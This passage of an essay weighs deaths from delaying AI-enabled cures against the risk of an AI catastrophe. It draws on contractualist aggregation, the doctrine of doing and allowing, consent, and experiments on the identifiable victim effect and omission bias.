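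Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, raises the related problem that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe them. A hostage described as Zeta has a one in 26 chance of being in the weak box, but the same person described as "the hostage in the weak box" is certain to die if the villain shoots that box. A delayed cure creates the same ambiguity. A patient described as Maria has only some chance of dying because of the delay, but if she is described as "the patient whom an earlier cure would have saved", she is certain to die because of it.

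Many people's intuitions do not fit neatly with either view. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a city that lets its ambulances speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people would accept that policy but reject a rule that forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them, even when braking means that five patients die. Some contractualists therefore combine the two views.

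### When everyone shares the risk

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies this dispute to AI. A philanthropist can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten patients, or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance that an AI catastrophe will kill them all. Funding the research would halve that risk, which would save 50 people on average.

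An ex ante contractualist would treat the patients, because each of them escapes near-certain death while each citizen escapes a risk of one in two million. The ex post view also favours the patients, because the catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. There is no possible outcome in which 50 people die, and if Arthur pays for the operation, he can be 99.99995% certain that nobody will die as a result. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's complaint almost to nothing. If the citizens' risks were independent, an ex post contractualist would instead prefer saving 50 people to saving ten.

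Some opponents of adding up claims allow it when the smaller harms are serious enough, such as when ten people face quadriplegia and one faces death. Curran argues that tiny risks do not qualify. If Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road, he must cross, despite a very small chance that a car will kill him. His claim to avoid that risk is too weak to compete with the child's claim to be saved, and Curran argues that the citizens' claims are likewise too weak to compete with the patients'.

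This conclusion depends on how small Arthur's contribution is. Curran explains that the citizens' claims are weak because Arthur can reduce the risk only slightly, whatever its original level. If the advocates of delay are right, a government that delayed the launch of a dangerous system might reduce the risk by several percentage points, which would give each citizen a much stronger claim.

The word "statistical" is also misleading if a catastrophe would kill everyone. When a million people face independent risks, we expect somebody to die but cannot say who. In an extinction, everyone dies, so the only uncertainty is whether it will happen. If the chance of extinction is 5%, every person alive therefore has a 5% chance of dying in it, however large the population.

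In "Obligations to Merely Statistical People" (2012), Hare asks whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves with the thought that no particular person is worse off as a result. An official who delays a cure might seek the same consolation, but an official whose decision led to extinction could not, because everyone alive would be worse off.

We may also owe more to people we know exist. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) compares firing a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person with destroying a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because there may be nobody inside who is owed a justification. The view seems to require destroying the box even if it might hold 100 people, which Zameska treats as a problem for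 contractualism in general. Applied to AI, the argument gives today's patients no priority over today's healthy people, because all of them certainly exist. It would favour both groups over future people who may never be born.

Suppose, for illustration, that launching a powerful AI now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting five years would lower this to 2%. Suppose also that a patient who will otherwise die within those five years has a 20% chance of a cure if the AI is launched now and proves safe. Waiting would lower her chance of survival from 18% to zero, and launching now would lower a healthy person's from 98% to 90%.

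If death would be an equal loss for everyone, a strict ex ante contractualist would launch now, even for the sake of a single patient and against the interests of eight billion healthy people. This is Frick's problem with the 1,000 miners on a much larger scale. Curran's version of the ex post view leads to the same answer, because when everyone lives or dies together, discounting each death by its improbability gives a healthy person the same claim as before, based on an eight-point difference in the risk of death. Zameska describes an ex post view that does not discount for probability. Someone who held it could not choose between the policies by comparing a 10% chance of extinction with a 2% chance, since everyone might die under either.

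People who allow some claims to be added together would probably wait. A loss of eight points is close enough to a loss of 18 to count against it, whereas a headache is too minor to count against a death. Few people would say that Harry must accept an 8% risk of dying to raise the child's chance of survival by 18 points. Added together, the claims of eight billion people easily outweigh the patient's. Francis goes further and rejects the most popular versions of both views, arguing that we should sometimes protect many people from a small risk even when a few others will certainly suffer the same harm as a result. But if waiting five years lowered the risk of extinction by only one in two million, each healthy person's claim would be as weak as those of the citizens in Curran's case, and by her reasoning the patient's claim would prevail.

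## The case that withholding a benefit differs from causing a death

Many philosophers think that killing people is harder to justify than failing to save them, a view called the doctrine of doing and allowing. They would therefore deny that the number of deaths from delayed AI settles what a government should do, even if everyone agreed on that number.

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard illustrates the distinction with a mountain rescue. A rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a boulder rolling towards a third man, Charlie, who can't get out of its way. If she stops to save Charlie, the other two will die, and most people think she may drive on. In another version, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. Pushing it would again save two people and leave one dead, but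 most people think she must not do it.

On this view, a developer whose AI kills people is like the rescuer who pushes the boulder. A government that slows AI down is like the rescuer who drives on, since it leaves patients with diseases they already had. If the comparison holds, 10,000 deaths from a late cure count for less than 10,000 deaths from an AI disaster, even if everyone is aware of both.

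The usual justification appeals to rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that the philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished negative rights, which protect people from interference, from positive rights, which entitle them to help. She thought negative rights were generally harder to override. Warren Quinn defended this view by arguing that if others may kill a person whenever they stand to gain more than he would lose, his own wishes count for nothing and his body in effect belongs to the community rather than to him.

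Rachels, by contrast, argues in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. In his best-known example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds him already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn replied that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much justification each needs, and neither man has any. By that reasoning, a government that let patients die for no good reason could be as blameworthy as one that killed them.

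### Whether the disease or the delay killed the patient

In the online debate around Bostrom's 2026 paper, some people objected to the claim that strict AI regulation would harm patients. They argued that most people would say a sick man was killed by his disease, not by whoever slowed down science. Patients also have no right to the results of research that nobody has done yet, except perhaps where the public has already paid for the work. A man with cancer can sue the factory whose emissions caused it, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure, or the agency that turned down her grant. People who argue this way would call the deaths a "cost" of regulation, as Bostrom does, and reserve "harm" for conduct that needs a stronger excuse.

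Their opponents replied with the case of a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient's life. They argued that the gunman harms the patient, and that a government that forcibly stops companies from developing cures does the same. The other side answered that force can't be what makes the difference, because a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient without using force.

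The argument that the disease kills the patient is the weakest part of this case. If someone holds back a lifeguard and a swimmer drowns, we blame that person even though the water killed the swimmer. The point about rights is stronger, because the gunman's victim had a surgeon ready to operate, whereas a patient waiting for AI has only the chance that someone will one day find a treatment.

### Imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it

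Another argument concerns consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to open and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. Häggström acknowledges that the model could do far more good than saving five minutes and that nobody knows the probability of disaster, but he argues that the driver, unlike Altman, at least asked the people whose lives he would be risking.

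The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate up to a 2% chance of extinction for AI's possible benefits, including protection from other threats. He can accept that risk for himself, but not for eight billion other people. Häggström adds that the risks accumulate if developers apply such a limit separately to each new model. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

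Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal. One reader objected that the analogy leaves out the patient's preferences, as though a social planner decided when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of calculating the consequences, but it also means the calculation can't show that a company is entitled to launch.

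In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom allows that the probability of disaster in his model could also stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die. In his simplest example, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Average life expectancy would rise to 700 years whether a launch had a 50% chance of killing everyone or was certain to kill half of humanity. Few people would think a company may kill four billion people because the survivors would live so long.

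In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Consent can't require everyone to agree because, as Häggström concedes, that would give each person a veto and stop almost any large project. He wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

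A majority vote to go ahead would expose the losers to a risk they had refused. Patients never agreed to a delay either, and a vote for delay would override those who want to take the chance. Defenders of the consent argument have to say that exposing a healthy person to a new danger requires her agreement, while leaving a sick person without a possible cure does not. This relies on the distinction between doing and allowing. Consent helps explain why that distinction might matter, but it can't persuade anyone who rejects the distinction.

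### Governments that forbid

The comparison between delay and the rescuer who drives past Charlie fits a company that decides not to look for a cure better than it fits a regulator. If a company wants to sell a drug and a patient wants to buy it, a regulator who forbids the sale is acting, and he backs the ban with the threat of punishment.

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) argue that the distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them has little force for governments in general. They assume that some disputed studies are right, including one which found that each execution in the United States deters about 18 murders. They ask whether a government without the death penalty could say that it merely fails to prevent those murders. In their view, if a government must choose between two packages of policies that are identical except that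 one includes executions, either choice is a decision about how many people will die. They argue that even a court that declines to stop a factory from polluting is giving the factory a right to pollute.

Sunstein and Vermeule also think the reasons for distinguishing between harming and failing to help among private individuals lose their force for officials. Private individuals who harm others usually show a worse character than those who fail to help. A general duty to help would take away much of everyone's freedom, and judging every omission would overwhelm the courts. But an official's character matters little when we assess a policy, and citizens who ask him for protection from dangerous workplaces don't infringe his liberty. Regulators who refuse to adopt a drug-safety rule that would prevent many deaths can't excuse themselves by saying they intended none of them.

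This also weakens the argument from lawsuits. American courts generally don't hold governments liable for failing to protect people from private violence, but Sunstein and Vermeule attribute this largely to limits on what judges can enforce. A government that failed to prevent a famine would deserve blame even if no one could sue it.

They suspect that the intuition against executions is strong largely because nobody can name the 18 people whose murders an execution would deter. If so, part of what looks like a moral distinction is neglect of statistical victims. Experiments on how people judge acts and omissions bear on this suspicion, but they can't by themselves show which judgments are correct.

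*Killing in Good Conscience* objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions. Other critics reply that the state kills on purpose when it executes someone, but not when it fails to deter a murder. This second objection matters less for AI, because neither a regulator who delays a cure nor one who permits a dangerous launch means to kill anyone. The first objection remains a difficulty. If a government refuses to take a healthy man's kidneys, two patients may die because of that decision, but they had no right to his kidneys. So even if governments are always acting, their citizens may have stronger claims to some things than to others.

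Opponents of AI regulation who use this reasoning to hold a government responsible for the deaths that follow from a ban must also hold it responsible for the deaths that follow from letting a company launch. Sunstein and Vermeule write that rejecting the distinction "only begins the analysis." Building a highway will predictably kill some workers, and whether the project is acceptable depends on its benefits and on how many people would die without it.

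### Taking away the safety net

Philosophers who keep the distinction need a way to classify people who remove someone else's protection. McMahan (1993) tried to supply one in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*. In his example, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter quickly places a free-standing net below. If the person's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he seems only to let the first person die, although he makes the same movements as the enemy.

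As Woollard explains McMahan's account, someone who removes protection merely allows harm if he provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise he does harm. The firefighter merely allows harm because he supplied the net and it hadn't yet caught anyone. McMahan also describes a man whose accountant is about to give away a tenth of the man's income by mistake. The money would save lives in a poor village. If the man phones to stop the payment, he lets the villagers die but doesn't kill them.

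One objection is that the enemy's malice affects how we see the case. Woollard answers with a case in which a private citizen needs the net to save his wife. She thinks he may take the net if it is his own, but not if it belongs to the person who is falling. His motive is the same in both versions, so she concludes that ownership makes the difference.

Others disagree about where to draw the line. Quinn treats every active removal of protection as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless treats every removal as allowing it. Matthew Hanser puts these cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is no worse than letting them die, unless what they need belongs to someone other than the person who stops them from getting it.

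### Three ways to lose 10,000 patients

Imagine a ban on a finished drug, a rule that slows research, and a refusal to fund research. In each case 10,000 people die who would otherwise have lived.

The ban comes after successful trials, when the company is ready to sell the drug and patients are asking for it. Under McMahan's test, the government can't say that it merely withdrew its own help, because it never supplied the drug. But the test strictly concerns protection that people already have, and the ban stops protection from reaching them, so Hanser's category fits better. Since the drug belongs to the company, or to patients who have paid for it, he would judge the ban more harshly than an ordinary failure to help. The trials also let people estimate how many patients the drug would have saved. The claim that the government caused the deaths is strong in this case.

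Now suppose a government limits the computing power companies may use to train AI models. Without the limit, there would have been a one in ten chance of a drug that saved 100,000 people, or 10,000 on average. The government still uses force, but against researchers who might have found a cure rather than a company that has one. A patient would have survived only if somebody had discovered the right molecule, a company had tested and manufactured it, and a doctor had prescribed it. McMahan's test is little help here because there is no protection to remove. Nobody owns a drug that doesn't exist, so the patients have at most a claim that others should not obstruct the people trying to help them.

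Uncertainty alone does not turn doing harm into allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of failing. If the victim dies, the poisoner has still killed him. The figure of 10,000 also already accounts for the one in ten chance of finding the drug, so discounting it because the research might have failed counts the same uncertainty twice.

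The claim that the government caused the deaths is weakest when it declines to fund the research, because it obstructs nobody and the scientists can look for money elsewhere. The government is then in a similar position to the man who phones his accountant. Even cancelling a grant halfway through would count as allowing harm under McMahan's test, because the government provided the money and the project needs more of it. Under Sunstein and Vermeule's argument, the government would still be answerable for its budget, but the money it saves might pay for vaccinations that prevent 12,000 other deaths. Every budget leaves some people unsaved, so if that amounted to killing, every finance minister would be killing people.

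Proposals to slow advanced AI development mostly resemble the limit on computing power. A licensing rule that held back a finished diagnostic tool would be closer to the drug ban.

### When the rescue endangers someone else

A drug mainly endangers the people who choose to take it, but an AI system that could cause a catastrophe endangers people who will never use it. Suppose a police officer stops the rescuer from pushing the boulder onto Charlie. Alistair and Bryan die, and the officer has used force to prevent their rescue. But he has not wronged them, because they had no right to be saved by crushing Charlie. Advocates of delay can argue that a ban likewise doesn't wrong patients waiting for AI, because they have no right to be saved by endangering others. This argument is better than blaming the disease for the deaths, because it holds even if a ban counts as an act.

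But this argument depends on the size of the danger. If the rescuer only had to drive past Charlie, with a one in a million chance of hitting him, an officer who stopped her would be letting two men die to spare Charlie a tiny risk. The argument also doesn't justify holding back an AI tool that reads medical scans and threatens nobody else.

People who accept the doctrine of doing and allowing rarely treat it as absolute. Most modern philosophers who think it wrong to kill one person to save others make an exception when enough lives are at stake, and Sunstein and Vermeule cite Shelly Kagan's remark that a low threshold might permit killing one to save ten. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removing a protection between doing harm and allowing it, and think that people must give up more to avoid removing a protection than to avoid merely allowing harm. Both ideas suggest that deaths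 from delay should count for less than deaths someone causes, though neither specifies exactly how much less.

Suppose that a delay would lead to a million deaths, and that each counts for a tenth as much as a death caused by AI. Without that discount, the delay would be justified only if it lowered the risk of AI killing all eight billion people by more than one in 8,000. With it, a reduction of more than one in 80,000 would be enough. The discount makes a large difference, but estimates of the danger from AI differ by much more than a factor of ten. If the delay doesn't make anyone safer, the discounted deaths still count as much as 100,000 deaths caused by AI, and no lives saved offset them.

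McMahan doubted that the discount could be very large. In a passage quoted on a page titled *doing and allowing*, he asks whether how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the entire extra life lost when she lets two people die instead of killing one. But dropping the discount would not by itself favour speed. If delaying a cure is murder, as Andreessen says, then so is a reckless launch that kills people, and the choice still depends on how many people each would kill.

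## Do people care more about identified victims? The experiments

Schelling predicted that strangers would pay for a little girl's operation but not to save a few unknown hospital patients. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help an identified victim more than statistical ones. Several arguments about delay depend on it. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal use it to explain the rescue of the Chilean miners, and Sunstein and Vermeule suspect that something similar accounts for much of the intuition against executions.

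Famous rescues seem to support Schelling's claim, but they are a skewed sample. In 1987 a toddler called Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. Newspapers cover such cases because they are exceptional, and rarely mention the named child whose appeal raises almost nothing, so it takes an experiment to find out whether identifying a victim makes people give more.

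It is difficult to isolate the effect of identification because an identified victim usually differs from a statistical one in several ways at once. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four of these differences. An identified victim is more vivid. She is certain to suffer without help, whereas a statistical victim only faces a risk. People judge her case after the accident, when it is easier to blame someone. She is also the entire group in danger, one person out of one. Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support only for the last explanation. People are more disturbed by a disease that kills 100 members of a group of 100 than by one that kills 100 people across a country. If people respond to the proportion who die, an extinction should alarm them more than any sick child, even though they can't picture its individual victims.

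### A family already chosen

Small and Loewenstein tried to isolate the effect of identifying a victim. In their experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost the money by drawing a card. Each student who kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost it, whom they selected by drawing a number. Some students drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterward. None of them ever learned whose number it was.

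Students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and those who had not gave $2.12. The experiment covered only 76 people, but if the timing made no difference, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about one time in fifty. The gap was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a measure of how much the gifts varied from person to person. About the same share of each group gave nothing, so the gap came from how much the givers gave.

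In the field study, researchers paid 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need. Everyone read about the same four families. Half the participants read that the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, but not which one it was, and the other half read that it would choose later. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it had not. This effect is smaller, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant.

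These two experiments come closest to the dispute over AI. People who are already ill loosely resemble the family that the charity has chosen, and the future victims of an AI disaster resemble the family it has yet to choose. But the evidence is thin, because both studies are by the same two researchers and they had 310 participants in total. It is also unclear why the gifts differed, since both versions of the letter aroused about the same sympathy and sense of responsibility when Small and Loewenstein showed them to another 42 students.

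### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, gave donors some information about the victims and varied how many victims there were. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless someone raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The sum was the same in both cases. Some students learned only that the children were ill, while others also learned their ages, their names, or what they looked like. The students then stated how much they would give. These were the average amounts, in shekels:

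| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Personal details made no difference for the group of eight. For a single child, the full set of details raised the average from 47 shekels to 84, more than students offered for all eight children together. But only about 30 students read each version, so the averages were unstable. Learning just the child's age seemed to cut the gift almost in half, but Kogut and Ritov could not distinguish that drop from chance.

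Kogut and Ritov found the same pattern in a second experiment with 112 students, who promised 53 shekels for an identified child and 36 for an unidentified one. Those who had read about the identified child also reported the most distress, and people who felt more distress tended to promise more. They concluded that emotion produces at least part of the effect.

In both experiments the gifts were hypothetical. Only the third involved real money, which 78 students gave to an organisation for children with cancer. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels for a single child and 3.22 for the group. But all the students had seen names and photographs, so the experiment tested whether donors prefer one victim to several, not whether they prefer identified victims to unidentified ones.

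If Kogut and Ritov are right, one patient testifying to a legislature may win sympathy that a delegation of eight would not. Their result fits poorly with the rescue in Chile, since 33 miners were trapped. The miners' families, the television coverage and the government's wish to look competent may explain the money spent on the rescue better than identifiability does.

### Teaching donors about the effect

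Campaigners on both sides of the AI dispute try to make people notice overlooked victims. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (*Sympathy and callousness*, 2006) tested whether this works. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for a survey and then asked them to donate to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in Africa. Before the appeal, half of each group read a short explanation that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

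Without the lesson, people gave $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only because people gave Rokia less than half as much. Donations in response to the statistics rose by nine cents, a change well within the range of chance.

The lesson may have sounded like criticism of people who give to named children, so Small and colleagues tested two wordings on 99 more people. They told some that donors give "more" to specific victims and others that donors give "less" to statistical ones. The wording made no difference. In a third study, people gave $2.38 for Rokia alone but $1.43 when the letter about her also contained the statistics. In the last study, some people did arithmetic before reading the appeal, while others described their feelings about words such as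 "baby". The arithmetic group gave less for Rokia, but neither exercise changed what people gave in response to the statistics.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to win support by pointing to an invisible graveyard. A legislator who learned that he had neglected statistical patients might respond only by caring less about the patient in front of him. Advocates of caution would face the same problem when appealing to the future victims of AI.

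However, the comparison between Rokia and the statistics is much less clean than the one between the two Habitat letters. Rokia had a photograph and a story. She was also one child whom a few dollars might help, whereas any gift can seem pointless when millions of people are hungry. Even if the result is sound, it doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

### Pooling the studies

*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results of a 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims from earlier studies. The average correlation between identifying a victim and receiving help was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size in the Habitat study would have been a difference of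 about 23 cents, compared with the actual difference of 60 cents.

The results varied a good deal from study to study. The average correlation was 0.10 when donors read about a single identified victim. It was slightly negative when they read about an identified group, which agrees with Kogut and Ritov. The effect was also clearer when the appeal included a photograph and when people gave real money, but the number of identified victims was the only factor whose influence the researchers could firmly separate from chance. The researchers left out Small and Loewenstein's two studies because they did not count the recipients as victims, so the average does not cover the design that best fits the AI dispute.

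A pooled average can mislead if experiments that find an effect are published and the rest are not. The 2016 researchers saw little sign of this publication bias. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) found moderate evidence of it using a newer method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis. This method fits many statistical models to the same results, including some that assume unfavourable studies are missing and some that assume there is no effect. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no average effect as if there was one, and the correlation after correcting for publication bias was 0.002.

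That last figure looks more precise than it is. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a general critique of the method, argues that the method can pull estimates of real effects towards zero, partly because it averages in models that fix the effect at zero. The arithmetic here supports that criticism. If models with and without an effect start with equal weight, as they do by default, odds of 15 to one give the no-effect models about 94% of the total weight. Even if all the other models put the correlation at 0.05, the average would be only 0.003. The odds are more informative than the average, although they also depend on assumptions about unpublished studies.

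The largest studies give a simpler reason for doubt. According to Majumder and colleagues, the three with the most statistical power all found effects close to zero, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. Small studies are more likely than large ones to find big effects by chance, so an effect that shrinks as samples grow deserves less trust.

### Two failed replications

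Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Rokia, using hypothetical donations, and found no identifiable victim effect. Identifying the victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations in the original study. In the replication it accounted for none, with a margin of error up to 0.3%. This rules out an effect close to the original size, but not the average from the 2016 meta-analysis, because a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to only 0.25% of the variation. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists only this attempt to repeat the study.

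Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online, 1,835 of whom remained after exclusions. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and imagined giving away part of a $5 payment. They offered about $3 on average, regardless of the number of children or whether they were identified. In the original experiment, names and photographs had increased donations only for a single child. That interaction explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original and none in the replication.

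Defenders of the effect can point to differences between the original experiments and the replications. Donors in the original Rokia study gave real money, but the replication used hypothetical donations, and people may offer a respectable sum to any victim when the money is imaginary. This objection is reasonable, but it has less force against Majumder and colleagues, because the experiment they repeated was hypothetical too. However, they capped the gift at $5, while Kogut and Ritov had set no limit, and in one version more than a third of participants offered the maximum. Some of them might have offered more for an identified child if they could have.

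The cap can't have hidden every effect, though, because the same participants offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less to children with Russian names and nationality than to American children. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated a different set of charity experiments on the same online platform, with 1,403 participants. They again found a preference for helping one's own group, this time of about half a standard deviation, and a stronger aversion to charities that seem wasteful. So online participants do reveal biases about giving when those biases are large enough. However, Feldman worked on all three replication projects, and a failure to find the effect would be more convincing if other laboratories reported it too, preferably using real money.

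Data from outside the laboratory are scarce and harder to interpret. *Compassion for all* finds that appeals on the crowdfunding website GoFundMe raised more money when they were for larger groups of victims, after allowing for the type of campaign and how its organisers described it. This contradicts the idea that donors favour a single victim. But larger groups may also have more friends to ask and higher bills to pay, and visitors to the site see many appeals side by side. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, finds instead that help declines as the number of victims grows, but neither paper compares named victims with nameless ones.

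Identifying a victim can even reduce help, because donors may not like what they learn from a name and a face. In some experiments donors gave less to an identified victim whom they could blame for his own misfortune, and in India they gave less to identified people from lower castes.

### From donors to officials

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people deciding what to do with a few dollars. Unlike these participants, an official who decides whether to license a drug or an AI model spends no money of his own, reads hundreds of pages of evidence, and has to defend the result, sometimes at a hostile hearing.

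In a 1990 study cited by Kogut and Ritov, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky found that physicians were more likely to order an extra test when they thought about an individual patient than about a group of such patients. This suggests that the way a case is presented influences even trained professionals. But the physicians were choosing treatments, while a regulator always deals with a group. In experiments that measure support for a policy instead of donations, researchers have generally found that stories about a single victim are less effective than other appeals.

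Even the studies that found a large effect give some reason to expect a smaller one among regulators. People gave much less to Rokia when they saw statistics beside her picture or had just done arithmetic. In another experiment by Kogut and Ritov, people who could give to a single child, a group or both treated the child and the group about equally. Officials who compare tables of expected deaths work under similar conditions. The effect might still influence them through voters and legislators, who see a patient on television but don't read the tables.

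Critics of delay therefore can't cite psychology as proof that officials neglect patients because those patients are statistical. They can still make their argument about blame, because an official can fear a scandal without feeling any special sympathy for a named patient. The failed replications do more to weaken the bolder symmetry argument, which holds that sympathy for visible patients pushes governments to move too fast. That argument depends on the identifiable victim effect, or on some other evidence that patients who testify are given too much weight.

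The size of the effect matters too. Suppose a rule would cause 1,000 deaths through delay, and an official gives those deaths less weight because he can't name the victims. If he discounted them as steeply as the donors in the original Rokia study seemed to, he would wrongly adopt the rule whenever it prevented between about 410 and 1,000 deaths. If he discounted them by about a tenth, roughly what the 2016 average implies for the Habitat gifts, he would make that mistake only if it prevented between about 900 and 1,000. Gifts of a few dollars are a poor guide to how anyone weighs lives, so these numbers are only illustrations. They also assume he can name the people the rule protects; otherwise he would discount both groups alike.

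## Do people judge a harmful delay more leniently than a harmful approval?

An official who feels no special sympathy for named patients might still give less weight to deaths from a delay than to deaths from an approval. Many people judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that results from not acting, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. People can show this bias even when they know exactly how many will die either way, so it differs from overlooking victims. If officials share it, publishing the number of patients who die waiting for a drug would correct only part of the problem.

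### The vaccination question

The standard test comes from an experiment published by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron in 1990 and later described in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994). Participants imagined that their own child faced a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate.

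For a parent who only wants the child to live, any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000 favours the vaccine. Most participants answered well below 9. The reluctant participants set their limit at about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk. Suppose the vaccine kills 6 in 10,000. A parent with a limit of 5 refuses it, leaving the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000 to avoid a risk of 6. If the parents of a million children did the same, 400 more children would die.

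People who defend the moral distinction between killing and letting die mostly object to harming one person for the sake of another. In this task one child bears both risks, so that objection gives a parent little reason to choose the larger risk. A regulator's position is different because the children a vaccine kills are usually not the ones it saves. Baron and Ritov report that participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the children the vaccine would kill would have died of flu anyway. They also mention a 1972 argument against seeding hurricanes to weaken them. The argument was that even if seeding reduced the total damage, it would hurt different people, and whoever ordered it would be responsible.

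The 1990 paper, reprinted as *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012), reports that participants were more reluctant to vaccinate when told that the vaccine's deaths would fall within a "risk group" of children, even though the overall death rate was the same and no test could show who belonged to the group. By this pattern, people should be more willing to approve a risky drug for patients who are already dying than an AI system that endangers healthy strangers.

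Parents' answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they do. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues mailed a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 said they had not vaccinated their children or would not. These parents were more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, which would be reason enough to refuse. But they also showed more omission bias on test questions, even after Asch and colleagues accounted for those beliefs. The magazine's readers are not typical parents, though, and almost half did not reply. Parents who had already refused the vaccine may also have answered the test questions in a way that justified their choice.

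### Judging what other people leave undone

Officials have to consider how others will judge them, which the vaccination question doesn't test. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to rate the morality of people in short stories. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In some endings John recommends a salad dressing that contains it, and in others he says nothing when Lendl orders the dressing himself. In every ending John wants Lendl to fall ill and lose, but in half of them Lendl wins.

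About 65% of the students rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one student rated it as worse. In another story, a witness wants an innocent driver to take the blame for an accident, and either lies to the police or keeps quiet. Here 68% rated silence as less bad, and nobody rated it as worse. Among students who rated silence and action differently, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

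Most of the students who judged John's silence more leniently said that he had done less to cause the illness. Spranca and colleagues suggest that when harm has another obvious cause, such as Lendl's own order, people discount the role of someone who could have prevented it. When a patient dies waiting for a delayed cure, the disease is always another obvious cause. Many people will therefore find it natural to say that the disease killed the patient, not the delay, whether or not they are right.

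The effect was smaller when John's intentions were clearer. Another 36 students read that he was about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it. Of the 33 who saw his intention as the same in both endings, only 10 judged the silence less bad, and none judged it worse. Spranca and colleagues also changed the form of the question, so the clearer intention may not explain the whole drop.

### The dispute over the vaccination studies

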